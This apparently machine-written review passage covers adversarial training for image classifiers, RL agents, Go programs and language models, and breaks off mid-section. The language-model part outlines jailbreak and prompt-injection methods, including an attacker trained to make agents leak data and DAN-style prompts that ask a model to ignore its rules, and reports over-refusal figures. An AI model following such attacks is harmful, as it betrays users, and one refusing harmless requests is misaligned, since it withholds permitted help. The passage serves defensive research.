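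Training on varied perturbations can still improve robustness to attacks not used in training. Kang and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on generated perturbations meant to cover several distance limits. Its average accuracy under their eight unforeseen attacks was 51.1%, compared with 39.8% after L∞ training.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, considered a developer who learns of new attacks one at a time. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with L2 attacks for 100 epochs, then fine-tuned it for 10 epochs after each new attack appeared. One version of the fine-tuning used only the newest attack. Another drew one known attack for each batch, favouring those with a high recent loss, and penalised the largest distance between an image's logits and those of its attacked versions.

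| Attacks known so far | Training | L2 | Spatial | L∞ | Colour | Worst of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | No penalty | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| L2 | Penalty | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% |
| L2, spatial | Newest attack only | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| L2, spatial | Mixed attacks, penalty | 59.2% | 65.1% | 15.4% | 63.3% | 15.3% |
| L2, spatial, L∞ | Newest attack only | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 7.7% |
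| L2, spatial, L∞ | Mixed attacks, penalty | 68.0% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 72.2% | 35.5% |
| All four | Newest attack only | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |
| All four | Mixed attacks, penalty | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% |

Training on the newest attack alone caused severe adversarial forgetting, the same loss of robustness to earlier attacks that curriculum lessons had caused without batch mixing. Accuracy under the spatial attack fell from 54.5% to 11.2% and then to 3.9%. But training on a new attack sometimes restored robustness to an earlier one, as when training on L∞ attacks raised L2 accuracy from 45.5% back to 70.5%. Mixing old and new attacks prevented most of the loss. At the last stage, mixing without the penalty gave 29.4% accuracy under the worst of the four attacks, and adding the penalty raised this by 5.5 points.

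Much of the final robustness was present before any fine-tuning. With the penalty, a network trained only on L2 attacks had 31.3% accuracy under the worst of the four, and three more rounds of training raised this to only 34.9%. The spatial and colour results come from 20-step attacks, while the L∞ and L2 results come from AutoAttack, so stronger spatial and colour attacks might reduce the apparent transfer. Accuracy was lower in a wider test with 12 attack types, where the best of ten networks, each trained on a single attack with various penalties or none, had 8.4% accuracy under the worst of the 12.

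A second bound motivates the penalty. It limits the difference between the losses under any two attacks by the average distance each can move the logits, plus a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. The bound doesn't require either threat model to contain the other. It does require a bounded loss, and the cross-entropy loss used in training is unbounded.

Training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks for each image gave 37.4% accuracy under the worst attack, 2.5 points more than the sequence. It took 61 hours, while the whole sequence took 27. An update for one new attack took about three hours. The sequence had higher average accuracy over the four attacks, 58.9% against 54.2%. Training from scratch did better on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

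### Choosing which attack to train on next

With many attacks, a developer has to decide how often to train on each. The method of Wang, Wei and colleagues treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each attack v has a reward R that is higher when its own loss has recently been falling and when training on it seems to have lowered the losses of other attacks. The chance of choosing it is proportional to its importance weight times

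$$\exp(\alpha R_v)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{N_v}}$$

where α sets the influence of the reward, N counts all choices so far and N_v counts those of attack v. The square root favours neglected attacks. After 1,000 choices it is about 1.18 for an attack chosen 10 times and 0.37 for one chosen 100 times.

Wang, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned networks on 21 attacks for ten epochs. Choosing carefully among the attacks during fine-tuning raised weighted average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 51.8%. Choosing at random with fixed probabilities gave 51.4%, and running all 21 on every batch gave 51.5%. The standard deviation over five runs was about 0.4 points, so careful choice made little measurable difference there. On SVHN, it beat the best alternative by 1.4 points. Running every attack took about 20 times as long as sampling them. All 21 test attacks were also used in fine-tuning, so they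 were unforeseen only for the original network. The result concerns the time needed to add known attacks and does not test transfer to unknown ones.

### Letting the defender reject an input

A defender might not need to classify unfamiliar attacks if it can recognise that it is unsure. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, trained networks to lose confidence as a perturbation grows. The target for an attacked image mixes the correct label, with weight

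$$\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{10}$$

and equal probabilities for all classes. At half the allowed perturbation, the correct label's weight is already down to about 0.001. Stutz and colleagues hoped that the network would remain unsure beyond the perturbations it had trained on. Ordinary adversarial training demands confidence in the correct label up to the limit, which is hard to extend sensibly to every other image.

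At test time, the network rejects any image on which its confidence is below a threshold, so an attack has to make the network both wrong and confident. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that the network rejects at most 1% of the clean images it classifies correctly. Both kinds of network in the table could reject images, and the error rates are calculated only over images for which the attacker could find a version that the network accepted.

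| Attack | SVHN, ordinary adversarial training | SVHN, confidence-calibrated | CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training | CIFAR-10, confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.03 (used in training) | 48.3% | 39.1% | 59.9% | 68.4% |
| L∞, 0.06 | 87.1% | 53.1% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| L2, 2 | 99.5% | 29.0% | 98.3% | 52.2% |
| L1, 24 | 99.8% | 31.7% | 98.0% | 58.8% |
| L0, 10 pixels | 89.4% | 3.5% | 72.3% | 23.0% |

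Calibration helped greatly against attacks measured by the other distances, but not against larger L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. The calibrated networks are also harder to test. On SVHN, the best single attack run caused an error rate of 23.6%, while taking the worst result for each image across 84 runs of seven attacks gave the 39.1% in the table. More runs might have raised the error rate further.

These error rates are not comparable with ordinary robust accuracy, because rejecting an attacked image does not count as an error. A network that classified every clean image correctly and rejected every even slightly altered one would have a perfect score. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, found behaviour close to this in a confidence-calibrated MNIST network. With attacks of up to 0.4, the network had 75.5% robust accuracy when rejections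 did not count as errors. For 99.3% of test images, however, an attacker could make it reject a version altered by 0.02 or less. If a self-driving car used such a network, an attacker could force a human to intervene by barely altering a road sign. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) argues that a network should reject the inputs it would misclassify, not every attacked input, because adversarially trained networks classify more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly.

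Chen, Raghuram and colleagues proposed counting rejection as an error when the perturbation is below a chosen fraction of the limit, and reporting accuracy for every fraction from 0 to 1. At 0, rejection counts as an error only for clean images, and at 1 the measure is ordinary robust accuracy. The MNIST network's 75.5% is its accuracy at 0. At a fraction of 0.05, or a perturbation of 0.02, its accuracy is at most 0.7%.

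Even if rejecting attacks carries no penalty, the option to reject may not make the problem much easier. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a network that correctly classifies or rejects every attack up to distance ε can be turned into one that correctly classifies every attack up to ε/2. When the original network rejects an input, the new one searches within ε/2 of that input for another that the original accepts, and uses its label. Such an input exists because the clean image is within ε/2 and the original network accepts it. Any accepted input in the search area lies within ε of the clean image, so its label is correct.

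The search is too slow for practical use, but the proof can be used to check published claims. One CIFAR-10 detector reportedly had 75% robust accuracy under L2 attacks of length 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at length 1.45, but the best known classifier had only 30% at that length. Tramèr found that 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time, mainly because most of their developers had not tested them with adaptive attacks. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, the best guaranteed accuracy was 39% at 4/255 for a classifier and 37% at 8/255 for a network that could reject inputs.

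## Does a learned opponent make an agent robust, or only able to beat that opponent?

An agent that trains against a learned opponent can raise its reward by becoming robust or by learning how this one opponent behaves. Its training reward looks the same either way, and the difference appears only when the agent faces another opponent.

Pinto and colleagues brought learned opponents into robot control because simulators are inaccurate. A policy trained in simulation often fails on a robot with slightly different mass or friction, and developers can't list every such difference in advance. Pinto and colleagues treated these differences as extra forces. Higher friction under a foot, for example, acts like a push against the direction of motion, so a policy that withstands such pushes should also tolerate a wrong friction value. There are too many possible forces to try them all, so in their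 method, Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL), an attacker learns which ones do the most damage.

The limit on the attacker's force works much like ε in image attacks, and an attacker with too much force makes training unstable. Within its limit, the attacker can learn to time its pushes well. In a task where a moving cart balances a pole, the attacker pushed the pole while it was upright, in the direction the cart was already travelling, so the cart had to speed up or let the pole fall. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have slowed down.

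Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random seeds, with an attacker (RARL) and without one. On four of the five tasks, RARL gave a higher average reward even when nothing disturbed the robot. The best policies from each method differed less than the averages did. RARL's best scored 5,444 against 5,093 on a two-legged "half-cheetah" and 5,854 against 5,418 on a walking robot, but it was slightly behind on a hopping robot and a swimming robot. RARL therefore helped partly because fewer training runs went badly. Its policies also kept more of their reward under most of the changes in mass and friction tested.

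The RARL policies again did better when the finished policies were frozen and new attackers were trained against them. This is a stricter test than replaying the old attackers. However, the comparison was with policies that had no adversarial training, and the new attackers used the same kinds of force as the old ones.

### Wind from the north or south

Training against one opponent can even make an agent less stable, as Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) argued in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*. In their example, a robot learns to walk east while an opponent supplies wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north. It may then fall over when the wind stops or comes from the south.

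In a simplified version, suppose the wind w is either +1 or −1, the robot leans by an amount u, and its penalty is (u − w)². Against a constant wind of +1, the best lean is u = 1, which has a penalty of 0, but the penalty rises to 4 if the wind reverses. Standing upright at u = 0 has a penalty of 1 in either wind, which is the lowest possible worst-case penalty. Training against one opponent doesn't reward the robot for staying upright. If the opponent retrains and reverses the wind, the robot reverses its lean, and this cycle can repeat indefinitely.

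Now suppose that there are two opponents, one for each direction, and each episode uses one of them at random. The average cost becomes

$$\frac{(u-1)^2+(u+1)^2}{2}=u^2+1$$

which is lowest at u = 0. The robot now learns to stand upright, and neither opponent could raise the cost by changing direction.

Adding randomness to a single opponent's actions does not have the same effect. Learned controllers commonly draw each action from a bell curve around a preferred value. If the spread is wide, gusts from the two sides mostly cancel out over an episode, so the robot never faces a strong wind that keeps coming from one side. The robot needs an opponent that chooses at random between whole strategies, and a standard policy network represents only one.

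Vinitsky and colleagues called their remedy Robustness via Adversary Populations (RAP). It starts several attackers from different random weights and draws one for each episode. The attacker adds its own commands to the robot's joint commands, and its maximum command is a quarter of the robot's maximum. Only the attacker that took part in an episode learns from it, while the defender learns from every episode. The objective doesn't require the attackers to differ, but if the defender adapts too closely to one, another can earn more reward by pushing differently.

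### Swapping opponents and changing the physics

Vinitsky and colleagues tested whether defenders had learned only their own opponents' behaviour by repeating training with several random seeds and swapping the opponents between runs. Defenders trained against one attacker earned high rewards against that attacker but very low rewards against attackers from other runs. The attackers all acted under the same limits, so unfamiliar capabilities cannot explain the failure. Defenders trained against three attackers did well against both their own attackers and those from other runs.

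The swap is good evidence that the defenders trained against one opponent were fragile. It is weaker evidence that the others were robust, because their opponents might have been poor attackers, as Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledged. The swapped attackers had also trained against other defenders, so an attacker trained against the finished defender might find weaknesses they missed.

Tests with altered physics do not depend on the quality of the attackers. Vinitsky and colleagues chose training settings using one set of tests, which changed the mass of the robot's torso and the friction of its whole body. They held out a second set of eight tests, which combined high friction on some body parts with low friction on others. The table gives average rewards over ten seeds. The last column is for domain randomisation, which trains without an attacker on random mass and friction values. Those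 values came from the same ranges as the first set of tests, which gave this method an advantage on the first set.

| Robot and test | No attacker | One attacker | Three attackers | Five attackers | Random mass and friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, first set | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, held-out set | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah, first set | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
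| Half-cheetah, held-out set | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Four-legged "ant", first set | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
| Four-legged "ant", held-out set | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against three attackers rather than one gave the hopper 75% more reward on its held-out tests. Training against five gave the half-cheetah 13% more on its own, but the number of attackers hardly mattered for the ant. A single attacker slightly lowered the hopper's reward on the first set of tests but nearly doubled it on the second. Vinitsky and colleagues suspected that Pinto and colleagues got better results with one attacker because they carefully chose where it applied force.

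Training with random physics beat training against the populations on the hopper and the ant but did badly on the half-cheetah, where the policy learned to handle low friction at the expense of everything else. With a different friction range, random physics was the most robust method there too. A developer who can choose a suitable range may therefore not need an attacker.

On the hopper's held-out tests, reward rose as the number of attackers increased to three, then tended to fall as it increased to the maximum of eleven. The total number of training steps stayed the same, so each attacker in a larger population trained less, but Vinitsky and colleagues did not establish that this caused the decline. They also could not determine whether populations help because they approximate a random choice between strategies or because at least one attacker is likely to be strong. *Robust Agents in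 Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a related method, MAESTRO, which varies the environment as well as the opponent by selecting the two as a pair.

### The cyclic attack on Go programs

Go provides a harder test, because researchers can train strong new attackers against a finished defender and count the attackers' wins. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a connected group of stones is captured when the opponent fills all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The Go program KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a tree search. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move. With 64 visits, KataGo already plays better than any human.

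Tseng and colleagues expected Go to be a favourable setting for a defence because the attacker can make only legal moves and the defender, KataGo, normally plays far better than a human. The obvious first attack to defend against was the cyclic attack, which four of them had helped discover. In this attack, KataGo surrounds a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring and captures all of it. A human can easily prevent this by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

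The original cyclic attacker won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 visits, and 72% when KataGo used ten million. Amateurs beat the attacker easily, so it did not win by playing Go well.

Tseng and colleagues trained attackers with the method that had produced the original attacker. The attacker plays against a frozen copy of the defender and learns only from its own moves. It can query the defender's network about any position but cannot see its weights or gradients. In the training curriculum, the defender starts with very little search, and its search visits usually double once the attacker wins 75% of games, or 90% at high visit counts. When one run jumped from 4 visits straight to 8, the attacker's win rate collapsed and learning nearly stopped, so Tseng and colleagues added the steps in between.

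### Training on selected positions

KataGo learns mostly by playing against itself. In December 2022 its developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of these games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. He added more variants as Go players found them, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. Training the original attacker further raised its win rate against the resulting program from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence. The attacker's new strategy was only slightly different from its old one.

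Tseng and colleagues' training compute figures show that one retuned attacker took about 1,450 GPU-days more than the original. That is the same 8% of the roughly 18,400 GPU-days that KataGo trained for between the introduction of the attack positions and the version this attacker was trained to beat. But well under 1% of KataGo's games in that period started from attack positions, so most of the computation counted as defence went into ordinary play.

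A retuned attacker then won 65% of games against the December 2023 version with 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from the attacker's games to the training data in February 2024, and by May its win rate had dropped to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older cyclic attacker against the May version for 293 GPU-days. The resulting attack used a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

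Tseng and colleagues also trained a non-cyclic attacker, the "gift attacker", starting from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned the cyclic strategy. It sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and needs to capture one back. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position, and this rule blocks the recapture, which lets one of the attacker's dead groups come back to life. The gift attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version with 512 visits. Wu's additions in February also covered this attack, and the May version won all 200 test games against it.

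### Nine rounds of attack and defence

These results did not show whether training against a longer series of new attacks would produce a lasting defence. To test this, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo and the original attacker. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. Once the defender's win rate stopped improving, the attacker trained against the new defender.

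With 256 visits, each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it trained on. It rarely reached 100%, even though the attacker's strategy was weak by ordinary standards. Defenders also continued to beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, whereas image classifiers trained on a curriculum without batch mixing lost their robustness to earlier attacks. The defenders probably kept their robustness for a reason similar to why batch mixing worked. Their training data still included games from every previous round, although Tseng and colleagues had not planned this.

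The final defender was robust to eight earlier attackers, but the ninth still won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Because the ninth attacker had developed through the same series of rounds, Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers that had never played the intermediate defenders. One of them started from the same early version as the gift attacker, found its own cyclic attack, and won 81% of games when the final defender had 512 visits. Even without using search, it won 13%.

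This attacker leaves many of its stones open to immediate capture. It lets the defender build a large ring held together by loose connections that are normally safe. Near the end, it threatens to cut one of these connections. The defender could escape by capturing one of the exposed stones, but it protects the connection instead and loses the whole ring.

Training this attacker took 1,401 GPU-days, just under 5% of the 28,296 that Tseng and colleagues count for the final defender. However, 21,681 of those GPU-days went into training the original KataGo, a superhuman Go program, before any defence was added. The attacker's training equals about 21% of the remaining 6,615, most of which went into training the attackers that the defender practised against. The defender's own training over the nine rounds took only 282 GPU-days, a fifth of what the new attacker needed.

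### How search and training raised the attacker's cost

The table compares attackers at three levels of defender search. The last column gives the total compute used to train each attacker, including any model it started from, as a share of the defender's. A dash means Tseng and colleagues give no exact figure in their main results.

| Attacker | Defender | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's share of computation |
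|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cyclic attacker | KataGo, 2022 | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| Retuned cyclic attacker | KataGo, December 2023 | 91% | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Gift attacker | KataGo, December 2023 | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Attacker with the larger ring | KataGo, May 2024 | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Ninth-round attacker | Final defender of the nine rounds | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Separate attacker, from the early version | Final defender of the nine rounds | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
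| Separate attacker, from the original | Final defender of the nine rounds | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

More search protected the final defender well against the two separate attackers, whose win rates fell to 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits. Adversarial training contributed to this protection, because the original attacker's success against undefended KataGo had carried over quickly to higher visit counts. At low visit counts, the nine rounds had not increased the compute needed for a successful attack. The attacker trained from the early version won over 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, which was less training than the original attacker had needed to beat the undefended program.

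The defender may still have been vulnerable at high visit counts, even though the separate attackers stopped improving in training. The original attacker had made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked. The ninth-round attacker trained against at most 512 visits, yet it won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Some attacks still work at high visit counts and others do not. Tseng and colleagues suggested that the successful attackers may have had more training, or that the outcome may depend heavily on the starting model, the curriculum and chance.

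They also compared the benefit of search with a baseline, which was how much extra search a program needs to beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. The defenders needed more search than that against the strongest attackers. The attackers always used 600 visits, so a defender with 65,536 had over a hundred times as many.

The nine rounds also weakened the defender's ordinary play. The original KataGo beat it in 66% of games when both had 4,096 visits. Go has no built-in conflict between playing well in general and resisting attacks, so the training procedure probably caused this decline. While choosing the mix of games, Tseng and colleagues found that too many games against the attacker greatly reduced general strength.

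### What the vision transformer ruled out

The cyclic attack also worked on other strong Go programs, which suggested a common cause. Most of them used convolutional networks, which build up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. In 2023, Wu proposed in the online discussion *Go has been un-solved* that such a network learns to pass liberty counts from stone to stone. This method is right in more than 99.9% of cases, so training does little to favour a more complicated one that also works for rings. He was over 70% confident that the main cause was a combination of convolutional networks and scarce data.

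A comment on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* had already given some evidence against blaming convolutions. It reports that networks with larger neighbourhoods were no better, although they had learned from old KataGo games rather than their own.

Tseng and colleagues tested the idea more directly by replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board from its first layer. They trained it from scratch on its own games for 563 GPU-days. With 32,768 visits, it played at about the level of top humans and won two of three games against professionals. A retuned cyclic attacker still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which had not trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The transformer misjudged rings even on an 11 × 11 board, where no two points are very far apart.

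The weakness can therefore occur without convolutions. The experiment did not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would avoid it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* presents another design, ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust to a set of cyclic positions than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable. The programs they studied all learned from games against themselves, which they considered a likely cause of the weakness.

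### Particular patterns, or too little variety?

The defenders in the Go experiments may have learned to recognise particular patterns without learning the general rule about rings, so each variation in the attack could be a new problem for them. The attacks from the nine rounds differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it. Tseng and colleagues judged that these differences hardly matter to a human, who can defend against all of the attacks in the same way after understanding the idea.

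Wu's comments on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, support a second reading, that the training had too few examples and too little variety. He pointed out that cyclic positions differ in many ways that affect the correct move. The ring may or may not enclose a protected space of its own, the group inside may be alive or dead, and every nearby group has its own number of liberties. These features can combine in an enormous number of ways. The same is true of ordinary fights between groups, but self-play produces those constantly and rings only rarely. Each attacker finds one or two weaknesses and then gains nothing by finding others, so a defender trained against it encounters only a small part of this variety.

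The two readings are compatible, since scarce and uniform examples could be why the defenders learned only particular patterns. But they would lead to different decisions. If the problem is a lack of variety, defenders trained on more varied attacks should eventually learn the general rule. If networks trained this way tend to learn patterns however varied the attacks are, training on each new set of attacks would fix only the weaknesses those attacks exploit.

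Some evidence suggests that training against a learned opponent makes an agent more robust to other opponents. KataGo took several hundred million training steps to learn to resist the original attacker, but it learned to resist the next major variant much faster. Tseng and colleagues noticed that the retuned attacker of 2023 built nearly the same shape inside every ring, and suspected that adversarial training had left it fewer ways to win. Yet the attacker with the larger ring needed only 293 GPU-days of further training to beat the next version of KataGo, about a quarter of what its predecessor had needed. The researchers attribute this difference partly to the predecessor's slow curriculum and an unlucky choice of strategy, so it is a poor measure of whether KataGo was becoming easier or harder to attack.

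KataGo may also have needed more training to recognise the early stages of an attack. In 2023, writing as lightvector in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu reported that KataGo had improved mainly in positions a few moves before the final capture. He expected successive networks to improve in progressively earlier positions. Until then, an attacker could still win by making the capture inevitable well before KataGo recognised the danger.

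The gift attack is harder to explain by the number of possible shapes. In *Beyond the Board*, Wu reported that KataGo's predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the rule against repetition, even though the rule decides the outcome. The shape is common in real games and usually harmless, and only the order of the preceding moves makes it dangerous. He suggested that the network had learned to treat the shape as safe everywhere. The network had seen many examples of it but very few in which the danger was real.

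One could test the second reading directly by training defenders on increasingly varied collections of cyclic attacks and measuring their robustness to variants left out of training. The nine rounds were not such a test because they produced only one line of attackers, and extending them would have taken too much computation. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Attacks that need less computation would help, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes one such method, MADRID, which searches for varied situations that cause an agent to fail and does not require training an attacker.

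KataGo has continued to improve since the last version that Tseng and colleagues attacked, in May 2024. The KataGo project released two strong new networks in March and April 2026. In August 2026, AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* announced that the Go analysis service had switched to KataGo's new transformer network, which gave stronger analysis and misread complicated fights less often. Both announcements cover playing strength but include no tests against newly trained attackers. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was weaker than a convolutional network given the same computation per move, so attacking the 2026 network would test whether a much stronger transformer still has the vulnerability.

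## Does training language models against a co-trained attacker protect them from new attacks?

An attacker has even more options against a language model than in Go, because almost any text might work. Co-training, in which an attacker and a defender learn against each other, could cover more of these options than a fixed set of attacks, because the attacker has to find new attacks whenever the defender learns to resist the old ones. Tests on attacks not used in training show improvements, but few show whether those improvements depend on the attacker continuing to learn.

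### One round of training

Wallace and colleagues describe a seven-step round for training GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker. GPT-Red mainly targets agents that read emails, files or web pages while working on a user's task.

1. Choose a task and one of the defenders in training.
2. Give the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak data, and one place to write, such as the body of an email.
3. Let the attacker try drafts on the defender and submit a final attack. Only the final attack counts.
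4. Check that the attack stays within the threat model. If it does not, the attacker's reward is zero.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task.
6. Score whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the defender completed the user's task.
7. Update both models by reinforcement learning, so that outputs with high rewards become more likely.

The check in the fourth step keeps the attacker from winning in ways that a real outsider could not. For example, an outsider may control part of a web page but not the defender's search tool or the user's instruction files. In jailbreak training, Wallace and colleagues also reject prompts that already contain the harmful material and only ask the defender to translate it.

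For the last step, Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The defender writes several responses to the same attack, and the algorithm compares each response's reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage Aᵢ is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. Suppose a safe response gets a reward of 1 and a harmful one gets −1. If three of four responses are safe, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each safe response has an advantage of about 0.58 and the harmful one has about −1.73. If all four are safe, every advantage is zero and the defender learns nothing from the attack. The defender therefore learns little from a weak attacker, which is why Bullwinkel and colleagues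 trained their attacker in advance.

### Why the training includes harmless requests

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* introduced Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The defender gains or loses one amount of reward depending on whether its response is harmless, and another depending on whether it was right to refuse or answer. Harmless requests discourage blanket refusal because the defender is penalised for refusing them.

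If both amounts are 1, the defender earns 2 for refusing a harmful request and −2 for giving a harmful answer. It earns 2 for answering a harmless request helpfully and 0 for refusing it. If all requests were harmful, a defender that refused everything would get the highest possible reward. When half are harmless, as in Self-RedTeam's 26,000 training requests, refusing everything earns an average of 1, while refusing only the harmful requests and answering the rest helpfully earns an average of 2.

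The attacker receives the opposite of this reward, so it can also win by making the defender refuse a harmless request. It rewrites harmless requests to look suspicious and harmful ones to look innocent. A separate reward for preserving the original intent discourages it from changing whether a request is harmful.

A defence that does not distinguish harmful from harmless requests well can make a model refuse both. *Chasing Moving Targets* compared Self-RedTeam with another safety method, LLM-LAT, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. LLM-LAT removed nearly all harmful responses, but it also reduced the share of harmless requests the model answered in the XSTest test from 92.4% to 0.4%. Wen and colleagues trained a defender on plain harmful requests without an attacker. It answered 99.6% of the harmless XSTest requests but only 49.6% of harmless requests written to resemble jailbreaks, so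 it had apparently learned to refuse requests that looked like attacks.

In theory, this kind of game could make the defender safe against every prompt. Suppose safe responses have rewards of zero or more, refusal is always safe, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy. The defender could always refuse, so its average reward cannot be negative. No single prompt can give it a negative average reward either, because the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt. *Chasing Moving Targets* proves a guarantee of this kind. Wen and colleagues prove a stronger one by requiring the defender to respond as well as possible to each prompt separately, which makes every response it might give safe.

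Both proofs define safety in terms of the reward, which comes from a judge model that can make mistakes. They also apply only at an equilibrium, and Wen and colleagues consider an exact equilibrium generally unattainable for large language models. A trained attacker may be unable to find a prompt that would work. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether an actual defender resists new attacks.

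### Attack methods that were new to the defender

Self-RedTeam uses the same parameters for attack and defence. Wen and colleagues argued that the opposing rewards pull those parameters in conflicting directions, so their method, MAGIC, alternates between training a separate attacker and defender. They first trained the attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, including role-play and persuasion, because an ordinary safety-trained model often refused to write attacks.

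To test both methods, they ran five published attack algorithms against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-4o judged the model's responses to harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, plain request | 25.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
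| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

Both methods lowered the success rate of every attack, although AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded on more than half of the requests. GCG, which uses gradients to search for text to add to a request, succeeded less often against MAGIC than the unmodified requests did, so this result is weak evidence of how well MAGIC would withstand a better gradient search. The attack algorithms were new to the defender, but some of their techniques may not have been, because MAGIC's attacker had already learned many ways to rewrite a request.

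*Chasing Moving Targets* reports similar improvements on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, and AutoDAN's from 17.0% to 10.5%. The evaluation of these attacks used different judges from training, so the model cannot merely have learned to exploit its training judge.

Attacks spread over a whole conversation remained much more successful. X-Teaming uses language models to plan such conversations and adapt them to the defender's replies. It succeeded on 76% to 88% of requests to three Qwen models before Self-RedTeam training and 62% to 80% afterwards. Wen and colleagues tested X-Teaming with ten strategies for each request, only one of which had to work. Its success rate was 94.9% on the original 7-billion-parameter model, 89.9% after Self-RedTeam and 85.4% after MAGIC, even though they had extended MAGIC's game to several turns.

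Bullwinkel and colleagues took the harmful requests for training from one collection and tested their defenders on stored prompts from four others. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker, the attack success rate fell from 23.7% to 1.7% on WildGuardTest and from 85.9% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak. On DAN, a collection of older jailbreaks that ask the model to ignore its rules, it fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. They suspected that their attacker had settled on too few kinds of attack to prepare the defender for DAN. Nobody had optimised the stored prompts against the finished defender, so they are an easier test than PAIR or AutoDAN.

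Scores from the three papers are not directly comparable. On WildJailbreak, attacks against the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 86.4% of the time in *Chasing Moving Targets*, 70.1% in the MAGIC experiments and 85.9% in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments. MAGIC's WildJailbreak scores also come from the same judge model that supplied its training rewards.

### Does the attacker have to keep learning?

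A defender might improve just as much by training on fixed attacks, which would take less compute. *Chasing Moving Targets* tested this with two copies of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one trained alongside an attacker and one on a fixed set of attacks. Both also trained on ordinary questions and answers to preserve their conversational ability.

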